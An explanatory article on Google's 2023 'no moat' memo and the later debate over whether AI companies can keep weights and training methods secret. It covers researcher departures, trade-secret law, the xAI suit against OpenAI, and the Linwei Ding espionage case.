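# The Google "no moat" memo and its claim that keeping AI technology secret was futile

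## What the memo said about secrecy

The "no moat" memo is an internal Google document from spring 2023. In it, Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at the company, argued that freely available AI models were overtaking those of Google and of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The memo is mostly about business strategy, but a few sentences are about secrecy. Sernau wrote that Google could hardly keep its technology to itself, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and outside research was catching up anyway. People have continued to cite those sentences in the dispute over whether AI companies can protect their methods and models.

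The title comes from an image used by the investor Warren Buffett, who compared a good business to a castle that needs a moat to keep competitors from making a credible challenge. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) lists the usual kinds of moat: size that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry, and a brand. Buffett cared most about how long an advantage would last, and Sernau's claim was also about durability. Sernau granted that Google's models still had a slight edge in quality but denied that Google could keep it.

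### How the document came out

Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, according to an unnamed source in a Bloomberg story by Love, Metz and Alba (2023), *'We have no secret sauce'*. An anonymous person then shared it on a public Discord server. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May, in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they had verified the document and changed only the formatting and the links to internal pages. Bloomberg named Sernau as the author within a day. The published text ends with a timeline that runs to 15 April, so it is probably a later version than the one Sernau first posted.

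The memo was one employee's opinion, as Patel and Ahmad said above the text, where they added that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Many readers still took it for Google's own view. Search Engine Journal explained what "scares Google" about open source, and Harrison Dupré's *Leaked Google Memo Shows Fear of Losing the AI Race* called the author a "Google exec". According to Business Standard's *Google behind in AI race, open-source communities a threat*, a Google spokesperson confirmed that an employee had written the memo but said it was not an official strategy document.

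### The leak of LLaMA

The memo grew out of an accident at another company. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Google and OpenAI offered closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send in text and get text back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which Sernau called "open source", as people in the field often do. Companies also guard algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building and training a model, which a person can carry in memory.

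On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the code for its model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, as CyberScoop reported. This was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak. It asked the code-hosting site GitHub to take down at least one copy on copyright grounds, and told reporters it would keep sharing models with researchers. Fortune (2023) contrasted this position with the closed practice of most other large developers.

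The leak mattered so much because of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which costs far less than training one from scratch. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, had made it cheaper still. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million. LoRA keeps that table fixed, trains two narrow tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original, so only about 65,000 numbers have to change. Sernau put the reduction at a factor of up to several thousand. People can also share the small tables separately from the weights they modify, so they could trade improvements to LLaMA without passing on Meta's file or, in Sernau's reading, falling under Meta's licence.

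Within weeks, hobbyists and universities had produced a string of LLaMA variants. A team from several universities released one of them, Vicuna, on 19 March by the memo's timeline, at a training cost of $300. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart of its results in *Leaked Google document* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's level, Stanford's variant Alpaca at 76% and Vicuna at 92%, one point behind Google's chatbot Bard. Sernau called this way of grading suspect. He put more weight on a Berkeley test in which people compared ChatGPT with Koala, a model that had cost $100 to train. More than half the time, they either preferred Koala or had no preference.

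### The main case

Sernau argued from these events that small models that many people improve quickly would beat large ones in the long run. He thought this had already happened with image generators, where the open Stable Diffusion had marginalized OpenAI's Dall-E. Outsiders were doing in weeks, with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Because fine-tunings can be stacked, each contributor could build on the last, whereas a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost those improvements. Sernau also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to stop racing OpenAI and work with the open community, where Meta was already collecting "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

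### The argument about secrecy

Sernau made his case against secrecy in three places in the memo, and it has three strands, which do not stand or fall together.

The best-known argument is about people. Google's researchers were leaving for other companies "on a regular cadence", he wrote, "so we can assume they know everything we know". He inferred that researchers take their knowledge with them, and that enough departures would transfer all of it. He presented this as an assumption, and gave no count of departures and no example of a method that had reached a competitor this way. "Everything" is surely too strong, if only because nobody leaves with a model's weights in their head. But a competitor does not need everything. If the few ideas that make the difference are small enough to remember, a handful of well-chosen hires would be enough, and a weaker version of the argument still holds.

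The memo's next paragraph argues that outside research would make Google's secrets lose their value even if nothing leaked. Institutions all over the world were building on each other's work and trying out many directions at once, on a scale that Google could not match, so others would find the same thing, or something as good. This argument depends on the premise that "cutting edge research in LLMs is affordable", and the memo's evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The $100 and $300 models were fine-tuned from weights that Meta had paid to produce. They showed that adapting a good model had become cheap, but were little evidence of what it cost to make one. Sernau did have one example of models trained from scratch, a set that the chip company Cerebras had trained in March, after which, he wrote, the community no longer depended on LLaMA. However, those models copied the design of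 GPT-3, which was by then almost three years old.

The memo's remaining argument is about control over how people use AI. Google and OpenAI let people use their models only through their own services, which allowed them to set rules. "But this control is a fiction," Sernau wrote, since anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a freely available model instead. This argument is about use, and it would hold even if no secret ever leaked, so long as the free models were good enough for the purpose. A month later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the same fact with alarm in a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to compose a message from a fake son begging for money, while LLaMA composed it. They saw this as a reason to think harder before releasing weights, because a company can update a closed model when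 people abuse it but cannot recall a released one. Sernau instead concluded that Google's restrictions achieved little, because the free models were already available.

His recommendation was milder than his diagnosis. He thought Google should make itself a leader of the open community, as it had with its Chrome browser and Android phone system, and that this "probably" meant publishing the weights of small variants of ULM, one of its language models. He did not propose releasing the largest models or publishing every method, which suggests he still saw some value in secrecy.

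Near the end, Sernau took up an objection his colleagues were bound to raise: why should Google share when OpenAI does not? He answered that Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI "in the form of the steady flow of poached senior researchers". He added, in the sentence later readers have emphasized most, "Until we stem that tide, secrecy is a moot point."

Retellings of that sentence tend to omit its first word, "until". The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race* says that, because of personnel changes, keeping secrets "is therefore moot". The earlier passage is also conditional, since it says Google's rivals will go on knowing what Google knows "for as long as that pipeline is open". Sernau therefore claimed that secrecy fails while researchers move freely between companies, not that it must fail whatever a company does, although his remark that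 secrecy was "always a tenuous proposition" leans toward the stronger claim. He did not say whether or how Google could stop the departures. If it did, his case against secrecy would rest only on the argument from outside research.

The memo's argument is also limited because Sernau considered only commercial competitors, above all OpenAI, and the open community. The memo doesn't discuss spies, hackers or the theft of Google's own weights, even though a leaked file prompted it. Meta had given that file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a data centre to get it. The omission matters to anyone who wants to apply the argument to security. OpenAI may learn a method by hiring the person who devised it, but that doesn't give the method to a foreign government or to a company that hired nobody. The reply to the objection about OpenAI is therefore weaker than it sounds. It shows that publishing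 would do Google little harm against the one rival that already knows, but not how much harm it would do against all the others.

### First reactions

Willison endorsed the memo on the day it appeared. He called it the most interesting piece of writing on language models he had seen in a while and thought its analysis would hold up even if the document turned out to be fake. He quoted the passage on departing researchers in full and took it to mean that Google had already found it hard to protect its advantages from OpenAI and would now find it harder. In a live discussion soon afterwards, he was more guarded about the models themselves, saying that people had hyped them somewhat and that he did not think any of them was quite as good as GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

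The hosts of that discussion collected the doubts in Latent Space's *No Moat*, the write-up on their podcast's site. One chief executive had told them privately that Sernau did not seem to work in the parts of Google that deal with AI, and that software engineers do not understand moats. Nobody seems to have settled publicly whether he worked on AI. Patel and Ahmad had called their author a researcher, but his LinkedIn page listed him as a senior software engineer at Google since March 2019, according to Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023). His role matters somewhat for his claim about what departing researchers know, because readers have only his word for it, but not for what he wrote about LLaMA, which anyone could check.

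Other objections concerned the memo's argument itself. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, championed open models but held that closed ones would always outperform them, because a closed developer can add its own work to whatever the open community publishes. If that is right, outside research helps everyone without eliminating the leader's advantage, and secrets keep some of their value. One of the hosts could not see why Google was panicking when it had its users' email, calendars and documents. Hazy Research (2023), a machine-learning group at Stanford whose members had contributed to the open models, similarly argued that the technical moats were eroding and had perhaps never been as deep as people thought, but that the moats of business and resources were "not going anywhere". Travis Fischer, another speaker in the discussion, took the departures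 of researchers more seriously than anything else in the memo, and suggested that they lead to more departures, because the brightest researchers leave once a company seems to be trailing.

Google's most senior public response came in July 2023 from Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division, Google DeepMind. The host of The Verge's podcast Decoder asked him whether the memo was real, and he said he thought it was, according to the transcript on Podchaser. He said that Google engineers often write such documents, that "these are just opinions", and that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, although he had not read it in detail. Emma Roth's article for The Verge, *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*, reported this as apparent confirmation, but Google had confirmed the memo two months earlier. Hassabis disagreed with the memo partly because Google and DeepMind had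 produced many of the field's breakthroughs over the previous decade, and he would bet on them to produce the next ones. He also said that open access to powerful systems carried a danger, since people without the skill to build a model could still reconfigure one for malicious ends. His first reason partly answers the argument about secrecy, because a company that keeps inventing depends less on keeping its older ideas secret. He did not mention the researchers who were leaving in that answer.

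## The dispute over whether AI companies can keep secrets

Sernau wrote about commercial rivals, but within a year the observation that AI companies leak had also become part of an argument about China. Some people argued that American companies should work in the open because their secrets would get out anyway, while others wanted the companies to guard their secrets far more strictly. Most of them did not mention the memo. The exceptions were two economists, who wrote about it within months.

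### Secrets as a barrier to competitors

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek called the memo central to the public debate over whether new companies could enter the market, but they rejected its main claim. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more, so a newcomer had to spend heavily before it sold anything, and chips, data and skilled people were all scarce. They also cited later research on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is how Stanford had made Alpaca. The research found that the copies matched the larger model on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth.

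However, they credited the memo with "an important insight" about secrecy. Trade secrets might not be the most significant barrier to entry, and a company might instead dominate by controlling the products and services around its model.

Sernau said that Google could not keep its secrets, whereas Vipra and Korinek inferred that secrets might matter less than other advantages, which could be true even if no secret ever got out. But they also describe trade secrets as a growing barrier elsewhere in the paper, because OpenAI had withheld the size and design of GPT-4 and Google had done the same with its model PaLM 2.

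Their account of hiring also complicates the memo's. A newcomer has to recruit at least some people who already work for the leaders, and those people will usually want a large raise to join a company that is behind. Sernau saw researchers' departures as a leak, but the expense of hiring them also keeps competitors out. Both accounts can be right, because Google's knowledge may flow freely to OpenAI, which can afford to hire Google's researchers, but hardly at all to a start-up that can't.

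### Andreessen's hypothetical

The argument about China became prominent in March 2024, in a quarrel between two investors on the social network X. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, partly because it had stopped making its work open. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

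Andreessen accepted, for the sake of discussion, that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943. In that case, he wrote, OpenAI ought to have security clearances, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", where a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug in a USB stick. He assumed that every such lab in the United States was already "fully penetrated", and that China received a fresh copy of their research and code each night. He concluded that the government had to nationalize OpenAI immediately.

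Andreessen did not want that to happen. In a follow-up post he called every part of the argument absurd, because AI is "math" and not a nuclear weapon, companies and open-source communities should be free to work on it, and the state should not take over AI companies. He was trying to show that Khosla's comparison led to a conclusion that almost nobody in Silicon Valley would accept. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, likewise reported that he meant to expose the folly of OpenAI's closed development and to paint people like Khosla as "AI authoritarians". He only partly persuaded Khosla, who agreed that the leading AI companies needed better security and said the government should both provide it and require it. Neither man mentioned the memo in the posts that Fortune reported.

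The line about full penetration was therefore an assumption in a hypothetical, and Andreessen gave no evidence of a breach. But he seems to believe a milder version. Tyler Cowen's *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* excerpts an interview in which Andreessen says, seriously, that it is very easy to steal a software company's code, and gives the same example of a janitor with a USB stick. Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* dates the recording to 30 January 2024, about a month before the quarrel.

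In that interview he drew on an old principle of computer security, that hiding a program's code leaves its flaws in place and gives anyone who steals the code a complete list of them. He thought it safer to publish the code, let many people look for flaws, and write it so that it stays secure even when attackers can read it. This principle is sound for ordinary software but doesn't fully carry over to AI models. Users of a well-designed encryption program lose little if its code is stolen, because the keys protect them, but someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself and can run it. Publishing the weights may help people find the model's flaws, but it ends any advantage the company had from being the only one with the weights. The argument for openness is strong only if that advantage was small or would have disappeared anyway, and the two sides disagree about whether either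 is true.

### Horowitz and the open letter of 2026

Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, has argued against secrecy more directly. In a talk reported by Columbia Business School, he said secrecy could not secure the American lead, since even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage. He argued that because information now spreads instantly and the country's adversaries are good at surveillance, clamping down on AI research would only slow innovation at home. He thought the United States should compete as it always had, as an open society in which "everybody can contribute".

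A harsher version appears in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the summary of a podcast episode that the firm reposted on 13 April 2026. *Ben Horowitz* says that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals "that keeping secrets was always a ...". The wording is the summary writer's, not a quotation from Horowitz. In an earlier interview with Fortune (2025), he emphasized the many Chinese nationals "who are helping our companies" and how hard it was to manage the relationship with China.

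Both the summary's argument and Sernau's rely on secrets leaking through people, though the summary doesn't mention him. But Sernau meant researchers who openly changed jobs, while the summary implies that employees pass secrets to a foreign country, and gives no example. Nationality alone is weak evidence that someone would do this. Even if some employees did, secrecy would not necessarily be hopeless, because a company that knew where the risk was could limit who sees what.

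Horowitz returned to the subject in July 2026. The American technology industry had suddenly become more supportive of open models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had just released a powerful and cheaper model called Kimi K3. On 24 July, 25 organizations, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). A podcast episode about the push to restrict open models, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), came out two days later. Its published summary covers security, competition and distillation but doesn't repeat the claim about secrets.

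The letter touches on whether AI companies can keep secrets when it says that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories did not cite the memo, and their claim is more modest than "always a delusion". A company may well keep its model safe for years, but a country that relies on a few such companies is badly exposed if one of them fails. The signatories also conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern for the law. The second concession would make little sense if closed companies had nothing they could protect.

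### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

The fullest argument for protection came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay series, Situational Awareness, argued that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, by about 2027. His essay on security, "Lock Down the Labs", doesn't cite the memo, but it quotes Andreessen's "swiss cheese" passage at length, without the follow-up that called the argument absurd. Andreessen had written the passage to ridicule strict security, but Aschenbrenner took it as a fair description of the problem and used it as evidence that strict security was needed.

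Aschenbrenner treats weights and algorithmic secrets as separate assets that need protection at different times. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of all the money and work that went into them. But he thinks stealing GPT-4 in 2024 would have done China little good without the algorithmic secrets behind it. In his view, weights would become critical once a model could do AI research by itself, because a country that stole such a model could set it to work at once and wipe out the American lead. Protecting them against a state would need new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take years to develop, so he wanted the work to begin immediately.

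Aschenbrenner argued that the methods needed protection sooner because researchers were already inventing the ones that AGI would depend on. Developers were running short of training text and were trying to get past this limit with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Any method that worked would go into every later model and could stay useful for years, whereas a set of weights soon loses its value as better models appear. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

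He estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years ahead can match a rival with about ten times its computing power, and a four-year lead makes up for a factor of about 100. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, so he judged those secrets to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He estimated that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

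The arithmetic assumes that outsiders would not find the same methods themselves. Aschenbrenner thought they mostly would not. He argued that almost all progress at the frontier now happened inside a few companies that had stopped publishing, and that academic research was "surprisingly irrelevant". He thought open models were strong in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, and he expected open models to fall further behind. Sernau had predicted the opposite. If Sernau was right about outside research, the factor of 10 to 100 shrinks however well the labs guard their secrets.

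Aschenbrenner was as pessimistic about the labs' actual security as anyone on the other side. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and no separation between teams, and that people talked at parties in San Francisco. A Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them.

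Aschenbrenner replied that a lab can choose how many people know a secret. In his view, probably only dozens of people at a given lab need the details of how to make a particular breakthrough work, even if many more need the general idea, and the lab can vet those few, separate them from the rest and monitor them. He wanted much stronger measures against a determined state, including data centres cut off from the internet, research in secure government-style rooms, and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Sernau had called secrecy moot only "until we stem that tide" of departures, and Aschenbrenner was proposing to stem it with powers that he thought only a government had.

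His figure of "dozens" is a guess, and the general idea may be more valuable than he suggests. A capable rival who learns roughly which approach works can stop trying alternatives and work out the details. Restricting the details then delays the rival, and the length of the delay depends on how hard they are to rediscover.

### The trading-firm analogy

To show that such secrecy is possible, Aschenbrenner pointed to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which make money from mathematical strategies that competitors don't know. Several people had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their secrets and their edge. His evidence is hearsay, but if it is right, it refutes Sernau's inference in the memo that rivals will soon have all of researchers' knowledge because researchers carry it in their heads.

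AI companies differ from trading firms in ways that weaken the comparison. A trading strategy earns less as more firms use it, whereas a training method works just as well when two companies use it, so it is more worth stealing. Trading firms also commonly use contracts to keep departing staff from joining competitors until what they know is stale, but California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce such contracts. Unlike traders, AI researchers come from a culture of publishing, and many of them want credit for what they find. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because the trading firms that people admire for their secrecy are the ones that managed to keep their secrets.

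More importantly, the firms in the analogy are protecting themselves from one another. Aschenbrenner recognized this limit. He offered hedge-fund security as an easy first step against ordinary economic espionage, and said that AI companies could not stop a full effort by Chinese intelligence without the government's help. A security expert had told him that even after a private company's crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if this was its top priority. The analogy is therefore stronger as a reply to Sernau, who was worried about OpenAI, than as support for Aschenbrenner's own aim of keeping secrets from China.

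### Secrets as a neglected problem

Barnett and Scher (2025) later took up the concern about methods in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They judged that protecting algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than protecting weights, and wrote that the secrets were poorly secured and could easily cross borders. They give no figures for the comparison with weights, and their discussion does not draw on the memo.

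Barnett and Scher also wanted secrets protected for a different reason from Aschenbrenner's. He hoped to preserve an American lead, while they considered a race for that lead highly dangerous and favoured an international halt to the most advanced AI development. A halt is easier to enforce if building a dangerous model takes a great many chips, which governments can count. A leaked method that reduces the number of chips needed makes enforcement harder. Barnett and Scher left open what existing law against corporate espionage can do, how much secure facilities would slow research, and whether anyone can limit the spread of a leaked secret. Neither side of the dispute has answered these questions with much more than examples.

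### Where the two sides part

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that the labs were leaking. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner even used the same sentences to say so. They disagree on what a company or a government could do about the leaks, and whether it would be worth the effort.

Part of the dispute comes from treating weights and know-how as the same thing. Andreessen's example is a janitor who steals files, Sernau's is researchers who take what they remember, and Horowitz's remarks about secrecy cover both. A lab can secure a file without restricting anyone's career, but it can do little about what people remember except limit who learns it or where they work next. Someone could therefore consistently believe that methods will always spread and that weights are worth guarding like a weapon. In 2024, Aschenbrenner held nearly the opposite view, that protecting methods was more urgent at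 the time than protecting weights.

They also disagree about the value of delay. Horowitz cited the Manhattan Project as proof that secrecy fails, and Soviet spies did get into Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner used an earlier episode from the same history to argue that secrecy can work. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. On Aschenbrenner's account, this error led the German bomb project to fail. Secrecy can therefore last long enough to matter against one adversary even if it eventually fails against another.

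Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how long it delays rivals and how much it slows the company's own work. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, and that one or two months would leave none. He argued that a country should accept a 10% slowdown, since an edge built at 90% speed is better than one that rivals instantly steal. That comparison is too favorable to secrecy because it assumes perfect protection with the restrictions and total loss without them. If the restrictions slowed research by a third and protected the secrets for only three months, Horowitz would have the stronger argument. Neither man gave evidence for the actual size of the slowdown or the delay.

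The answer also depends on who the secret is being kept from. Even if China already had all of the technology, Russia, Iran, North Korea and thousands of companies might have none of it, and publishing would give it to all of them. Aschenbrenner made this point about hostile states, and it is the weakest point in Andreessen and Horowitz's case for openness. However, Barnett and Scher raised as an open question whether strict secrecy may make it harder for governments to trust any agreement to limit AI projects, because they could not see into one another's.

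## What leaves with a researcher and what has to be stolen

Sernau assumed that competitors knew "everything we know" because Google's researchers had gone to work for them. But an AI company's knowledge is spread over its researchers' memories, its documents and code, and the weights of its models. Researchers who change jobs take their memories with them, but they have to copy documents and code, which usually breaks their contract and may be a crime. Weights are far too large to remember, so they have to be copied too.

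### The departures of 2026

The departures Sernau complained about have not stopped. In one week of June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol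 Vinyals and Quoc Le, three long-standing colleagues, went with him.

Researchers who leave can also come back, as Shazeer did. He and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He left Google in 2021, before Sernau wrote the memo, after the company refused to release a chatbot he had helped to build, and he co-founded a start-up, Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to get him back, and he stayed for less than two years, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The deal also gave Google a licence to Character.AI's technology, and Google was surely paying for what Shazeer might invent next as well as for what he remembered, so the sum is not simply the price of what one researcher knows.

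Shazeer helped run Gemini until June 2026, so he presumably knows which methods it uses and which ones Google tried and dropped. That is the kind of knowledge Sernau had in mind, although there is no public evidence that Shazeer has passed any of it on. Jumper's move supports Sernau less, because DeepMind published AlphaFold's method in detail and Anthropic probably hired him more for his judgement than for a secret.

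Dean's departure fits the memo least well. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) reports that Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, will supply it with computing power and plans to do research with it, and says this was not a loss of talent in the usual sense. MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026) also emphasized the investment. A company can sometimes keep a stake in what its departing researchers do next, but Sernau wrote as if they either stayed or went to a competitor. Investors were still unhappy, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 4% lower on the day of the news.

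### What the law lets people take

Google can do little to stop such moves in California. An 1872 statute voids nearly all contracts that keep people from practising a lawful trade, including non-compete agreements of the kind that trading firms use. Under a state law in effect since 2024, these agreements are unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. An engineer in Mountain View can therefore resign from Google and start at OpenAI the next week.

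British courts do enforce non-competes if they are reasonable in scope and length. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them in Britain to keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. If methods improve as fast as Aschenbrenner estimated, what a researcher knows loses much of its value over a year away. Google can therefore use non-competes to slow the "tide" of departures in London, which it can't do at its headquarters, but it has to pay people not to work and may put off some it would like to hire.

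In California, companies rely mainly on trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can include what people have memorized as well as files, but not the general skill and experience they gain on the job. The distinction is hard to draw for someone whose skill is training large models. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also bars judges from blocking or restricting a new job merely because of what the person knows. They need evidence that the person is likely to misuse it.

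### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI tried to use trade-secret law against something close to the process Sernau described. Eight of its engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, in August and OpenAI in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The company alleged that Li had downloaded its source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and that another engineer had copied source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer.

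The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) gives Judge Rita Lin's tentative view of xAI's suit against OpenAI, before she first dismissed it in February. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, or if it discloses or uses it without the owner's consent. In Lin's view, xAI had alleged no facts from which one could plausibly infer that OpenAI had done any of these things or told anyone else to. An OpenAI recruiter had exchanged encrypted messages with Li and reacted warmly to an unknown remark at around the time of a download, but Lin did not consider this enough to support the inference.

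xAI also argued that OpenAI was answerable for its employees. For that, Lin wrote, xAI had to show that they used the secrets in their work at OpenAI and at least partly for its benefit. Li never worked there. As for the engineer who had copied code before he started, nothing indicated that he used it afterwards. If taking the files were enough, Lin reasoned, any company that unknowingly hired such a person would face a lawsuit.

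xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training techniques, which Li understood. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the suit with prejudice, meaning that xAI may not file it again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Asking candidates about their past work is "a routine part of the hiring process", she wrote in the order, which MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes.

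Lin left open whether anything had leaked. She ruled on the complaint alone, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and she thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees. Li has denied wrongdoing. But Lin's reasoning leaves a company with little recourse against a competitor that hires its people and simply lets them work. Even with more facts, xAI would have had to prove that a particular stolen file or method had shaped something inside OpenAI's models. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this perhaps the harder problem. So far, the courts have not refuted Sernau's claim about know-how.

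### How many people have to know

If the law can't stop know-how from leaving with researchers, a company can still limit how many people have it and try harder to keep them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 30 people know a method, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 96%. If only 12 people know the method and each has a 3% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves falls to 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31%.

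The company needs both changes to get the risk that low. With 12 people who each have a 10% chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing at least one is still 72%, and with 30 people at 3% it is 60%. The risk also grows over time. Over three years, even the stricter company has a 67% chance of losing at least one of the 12, if it replaces those who leave. On these numbers, secrecy protects a lead for a few years at best, which might be all that a company with a short lead wants.

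However, the calculation counts departures, not all of which lead to leaks. The person may retire, move to a university or start a company in another field. Someone who joins a competitor may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of a lawsuit. The competitor may also be unable to use the method, because it depends on software or chips the competitor doesn't have or because the new hire understood only part of it. If one departure in five ends with a competitor using the method, the yearly risk falls from 96% to about 45% for the looser company, and from 31% to about 7% for the stricter one.

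The calculation also leaves out the fact that colleagues often leave together, as Dean's group did and as the eight did at xAI. For a given average rate of departures, this makes a year without any loss more likely, but it makes the losses worse when they come, because a group can rebuild what no member could alone. People can also pass on a method without leaving, for example in a job interview. By xAI's account, a competitor learned from Li without ever employing him.

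Sernau's assumption therefore looks reasonable for a company like Google in 2023, where hundreds of people seem to have known the important methods and changed employers freely. It looks much less reasonable for a method that only a dozen well-paid people know.

### The files Linwei Ding took

While Sernau was writing about researchers who left openly, another Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was copying the company's files. Google had hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded confidential documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, two days before SemiAnalysis published the memo. During that time he discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another,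 Zhisuan.

Ding took more than 2,000 pages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one machine for training large models. The pages did not include any model's weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

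Google did not notice the theft for about a year and a half. Ding copied the material in a form that Google's monitoring software did not catch, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Google locked him out of its network only in late 2023, after learning that he had publicly presented his start-up to investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By then he had been travelling to and from China for more than a year.

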